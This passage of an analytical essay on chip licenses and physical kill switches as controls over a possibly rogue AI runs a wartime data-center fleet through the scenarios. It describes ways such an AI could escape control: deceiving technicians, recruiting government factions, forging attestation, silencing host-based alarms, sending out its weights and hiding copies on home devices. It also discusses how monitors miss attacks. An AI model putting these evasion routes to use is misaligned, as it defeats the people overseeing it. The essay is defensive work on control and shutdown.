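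If the government split into factions, the AI could offer its help to whichever side was willing to sign licenses. A faction with three of the five keys could license the whole fleet, and the chips would accept its licenses whether or not that faction was the legitimate government. If each batch of chips had separate keys, two factions might each end up controlling part of the fleet.

The keys might belong to someone other than the government that uses the chips. Castro notes in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that either the chipmaker or the US government could issue licenses, and argues that even close allies would resent Washington's power to shut down their computers. If an allied government had entrusted its defense to an AI running on such chips, it might see the license as a foreign threat and ask the AI to help remove it.

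The AI would then have people to do the physical work it can't do itself. A technician it had deceived would have to work in secret, one server at a time, but a government or faction could openly order whole teams to do the same work. These teams could install the circuit boards used to forge attestation reports, or take chips to a state laboratory to look for a flaw that software could exploit across the fleet. Soldiers could also guard the data centers, so officials who had refused to renew the licenses would have to get past them to cut the power.

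## What would have to back up a chip license?

People who can get into a data center can stop its chips in minutes by cutting the power, while weekly licenses could take up to seven days to run out. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI that runs only in data centers. A license therefore adds little at a known site with cooperative staff. It matters more when nobody knows where the site is, when the nearest reliable team is a day's travel away, or when the soldiers guarding it want the chips to keep running.

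### What a license adds to a power cut

Suppose the wartime fleet occupies ten sites with 1,000 chips each, and the government revokes the licenses one day after a renewal. With licenses alone, the AI can run all the chips for six more days, or 60,000 chip-days. If teams also cut the power at nine of the sites within two hours, it has 750 chip-days at those nine and 6,000 at the tenth. The total is 6,750, about a ninth as much. Without licenses, the tenth site would keep running until someone got in.

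A license can also keep chips stopped after a brief power cut. In Petrie's basic firmware and circuit designs, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. A team that held a building for five minutes and cut the power could therefore stop every chip in it until the authority signed new licenses, as long as the AI had no spare ones saved. Without a license check, the chips could start again as soon as anyone restored the power.

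This control over restarting matters because the AI's programs and notes would still be on the servers' drives. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the threat puts people back in the original danger. The government should therefore erase or replace the drives before it signs any new licenses. Gruetzemacher also suggests requiring two people to authenticate in person before large energy systems restart after an emergency shutdown, and a data center could adopt the same rule.

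Cutting the network leaves the chips running but makes it much harder for the AI to send out its weights, give orders or lobby officials. Since the AI could send out a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes, staff should disconnect the network first and the power immediately afterward. If they can't get into the building, they could cut the fiber outside it and let the licenses run out.

### Switches that the AI can't operate

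Many of the power controls in a data center are computers. Power strips in the racks often accept commands over the network, and a building-management system may open and close the large breakers. An AI that administers these systems could ignore an order to switch off the power, or turn it back on a minute later. But it couldn't stop someone from unplugging a cable or opening a hand-operated switch that physically separates the contacts.

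Whether an emergency power-off button is as reliable depends on its wiring. If the wires run directly to the breakers, the button should work whatever the AI has done to the network. If they run to a controller programmed to respond to the button, the AI may have changed the program. The government should have an electrician trace the wires before the handover, then test the button on a room full of running servers.

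Cutting the grid supply wouldn't stop the chips, because batteries take over at once and generators start automatically. Staff need a switch between that backup equipment and the servers. The government could still block fuel deliveries without entering the site. Ten thousand H100s would draw about 14 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, and diesel generators would burn more than 80,000 liters a day to power them. A site with two days of fuel would run out before a newly renewed weekly license expired. If the site had its own gas turbines, someone would have to close a valve on the pipeline.

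Staff also have to find every network connection. Management controllers often use a separate network, and the AI could have ordered a satellite or cellular link during the war as backup communications. Purchase records kept outside the AI's systems would help staff find such a link, as would checking the roof for antennas.

Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution keep a physical shutdown that people control and nobody can bypass by cyber means alone. He also wants emergency breakers to fail safe by disconnecting if someone tampers with them. A wartime government might hesitate, since an enemy could then black out a data center by damaging its breakers. Short licenses involve the same tradeoff.

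### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a government has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared weakness defeats all three. The chance of total failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

Nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to about 5.0%, but halving the chance of the weakness would reduce it to 2.6%.

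In the wartime case, the three safeguards might be a license check in the chip, a software agent that reports the chip's location, and an alarm for suspicious activity. The agent and the alarm both run on the host, which the AI controls, so the chance that all three fail is the license check's 10%. Moving the alarm to equipment that the AI doesn't administer would cut that to 1%, if failures of the license check and the alarm are unrelated and people respond to the alarm in time.

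| Safeguard | What it relies on | What host privilege lets the AI do |
|---|---|---|
| License check in the chip | Signed firmware or fixed circuits, and a secure signing key | Look for a flaw, but not switch the check off |
| Location agent on the host | Host software | Change the reports |
| Alarm on the host | Host software | Silence it |
| Location reply signed by the chip | The chip's identity key, its firmware and honest landmarks | Delay or block the reply |
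| The electricity company's meter | Equipment outside the data center | Nothing, if the AI can't reach the meter's network |
| Hand-operated breaker | A person who can reach it and is willing to use it | Nothing directly |

Some of these safeguards could fail together for less obvious reasons. A firmware license check and a signed location reply both depend on the chipmaker's firmware, so one flaw in secure boot might defeat both. The meter and the breaker don't share that flaw, but one bribed technician might have access to both.

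An attack that gets past one copy of an AI monitor will probably get past other copies too. In a test reported by Axios, Anthropic gave a monitor ten chances to catch each of 40 specially designed attacks. It caught eight of them every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never, so its average catch rate was at least 23%. If the misses had been independent, a monitor with that catch rate would have missed only about three of the attacks all ten times.

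### Preventing tampering or noticing it

Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples. The agency can't physically stop a country from diverting the material, but it can make diversion hard to hide. Existing technology is also closer to meeting this standard. Barnett and colleagues give data center inspections their highest rating for technical readiness and controls built into chips their lowest.

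A country usually needs weeks or months to turn diverted material into a weapon, which gives other governments time to respond. Evidence of tampering with a chip is useful only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the AI needs.

Inspections could meet this condition against slow physical attacks. At ten minutes per server, a technician fitting the circuit boards used in the DDRop attack could alter about 240 of the fleet's 1,250 servers in a five-day week. A random inspection of 30 servers would then have a more than 99% chance of including at least one altered server.

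A software attack could be much faster. If the AI found a flaw in the license check, it could exploit that flaw across the fleet within minutes. It could also finish copying out its weights within the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. An early alarm would help. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but the company made that judgment after it knew what to look for.

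People may also be slow to decide what to do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials' choices may depend on whom they blame, as in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran. Somani and colleagues recommend setting escalation rules in advance and practicing them regularly.

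At least the first response to an AI that acts within hours should be automatic. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. He prefers deliberate steps of increasing severity against a hostile AI, partly because a false alarm that shut down critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. A data center could combine the two by having an alarm automatically block outgoing traffic for an hour while people decide whether to cut the power. The country's air defenses would need a separate, tightly limited channel to keep working during that hour.

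False alarms would still be a problem. If the system checked each of the 10,000 chips once a day and gave one false alarm per million checks, it would interrupt the fleet three or four times a year. The AI or the enemy could also trigger alarms on purpose until staff stopped trusting them.

Staff can use the electricity meter to tell when a license check has failed. When the licenses run out, chips that were drawing about 7 megawatts should go idle. If the reading barely changes, staff know within minutes that they need to cut power at the breaker. Ansari cautions that nobody has published error rates for using power data to detect AI training, but telling 10,000 busy chips from 10,000 idle ones should be much easier. The meter would be less useful if the AI kept only 500 chips running, because their draw of about a third of a megawatt might not stand out among thousands of idle servers.

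### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Even a superintelligent AI can't push current through an open switch. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that security engineers could build on such facts, because any AI would have to work within the limits of computation, information and physics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI is trying to read. As the AI becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the AI can learn nothing from the encrypted text except roughly how long the message is, however much computing power it has.

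Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each of these measures to slow the AI down, take it more effort to get past, and raise the chance that someone notices the attack, but they don't claim that the defense would be perfect. They also think that persuading people is an unreliable method for an AI, especially if several people have to approve an action.

A chip license relies on some limits that are more certain than others. The laws of physics prevent an AI from making a chip's reply travel faster than light. It is less certain that an AI can't forge a signature. Nobody has published a practical way to forge well-designed signatures with today's computers, but there is no proof that none exists.

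*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to their report, objects that people have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards with only human skill. The Stuxnet worm reached computers that had no internet connection. Someone can talk an employee into opening a shielded room or handing over a key, and even a very slow connection might carry enough data to do harm. The essay also argues that there might not be time for repeated security reviews if AI improved quickly, and that an AI might discover new science the designers hadn't considered. It describes the argument for requiring several people as more convincing, but leaves open whether the AI's chance of persuading them all could be made vanishingly small.

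These objections describe ways around the limits and don't show that an AI could break them. Stuxnet reached computers that weren't connected to the internet, and someone who hands over a key bypasses the encryption without breaking it. The wartime government should therefore prefer safeguards that leave few ways around them. Once staff have opened a breaker and removed the cables behind it, the main danger is that someone will reconnect them, and guards who don't receive their orders through the AI's network can prevent that. The signature on a license may be just as hard to defeat directly, but the AI can still get around it by persuading the officials who sign.

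### If the AI has already spread

Revoking the fleet's licenses won't stop copies running elsewhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, but thought they would probably be better wherever the targets are known.

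The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. One explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so a data center's servers might survive while the surrounding power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

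The second is to shut down the internet. Governments could make the companies that run its main networks withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. They could also shut down the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 root server operators have headquarters in US territory, but many other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, about 600 undersea cables, and many private links. Vermeer thinks even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

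The third is to release other AI tools, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher would save them for cleaning up after other measures had contained the AI. He says that cleanup could be hard because an AI could split its weights among many home devices and leave behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI once the emergency appears to be over.

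Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan ahead and focus on prevention. For the wartime government, this is a strong reason to spend more on keeping the weights inside the data centers than on shortening licenses from a week to a day. If most of the world's chips had license checks, governments could do less damage by letting licenses lapse at suspected data centers while the power grid and the internet kept working. But this would not stop copies on older chips without a check.

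### A test of licensed chips

Skilled attackers could settle much of the disagreement about chip licenses by trying to defeat one. As of April 2026, nobody had tested Petrie's off-switch or the guarantee processor against physical attacks, according to Ansari. A firmware license would be easier to test first because it doesn't need new chips.

A useful trial might put 100 chips in ordinary servers, in a laboratory with no outside network connection and a power switch that staff operate by hand. The isolation would have to be physical, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Some attackers would be capable AI systems with host privilege and the firmware files, running on separate computers in the same laboratory. Others would be independent security teams with the same access, and some of those teams would also get laboratory equipment. All attackers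 would have practice chips that they were free to ruin. To succeed, an attacker would have to keep chips computing after their licenses ran out, including chips that nobody had practiced on.

The attackers should have several months. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a trial of a few days could easily miss serious flaws. The organizers should also plant flaws of varying difficulty without telling the attackers where they are. If the attackers missed most of these, their failure to find real flaws would be weak evidence that the license check was sound.

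Comparing the teams' results would give a rough estimate of how many flaws they had missed. Suppose one team found eight real flaws, another found six, and four of those were found by both. A standard estimate of the total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The teams would have found ten between them, so about two would be left. The true number could be higher, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

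The worst result would be a software-only bypass that worked on physically unmodified chips, particularly if an AI system found it without human help. One such bypass would be enough to reject that version of the license. The chipmaker could fix a firmware flaw and try again, but fixing a flaw in the circuits would mean making new chips. It would also count heavily against the design if a technician could disable a chip's license in a few minutes without leaving a mark, or if an alarm outside the host failed to detect the bypass.

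The result would be encouraging if the teams found the planted flaws but no working attack of their own, and if physical attacks took hours per chip and left visible damage. The number of attempts would matter too. If an attack had a 10% chance of success each time, 30 independent attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But thirty copies of the same AI model wouldn't make independent attempts, so the trial should include models from several developers.

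Even a good result would apply only to the chips, firmware and AI systems in the trial. The laboratory should keep the chips and repeat the trial with each much more capable model before anyone lets that model manage a fleet of licensed chips.
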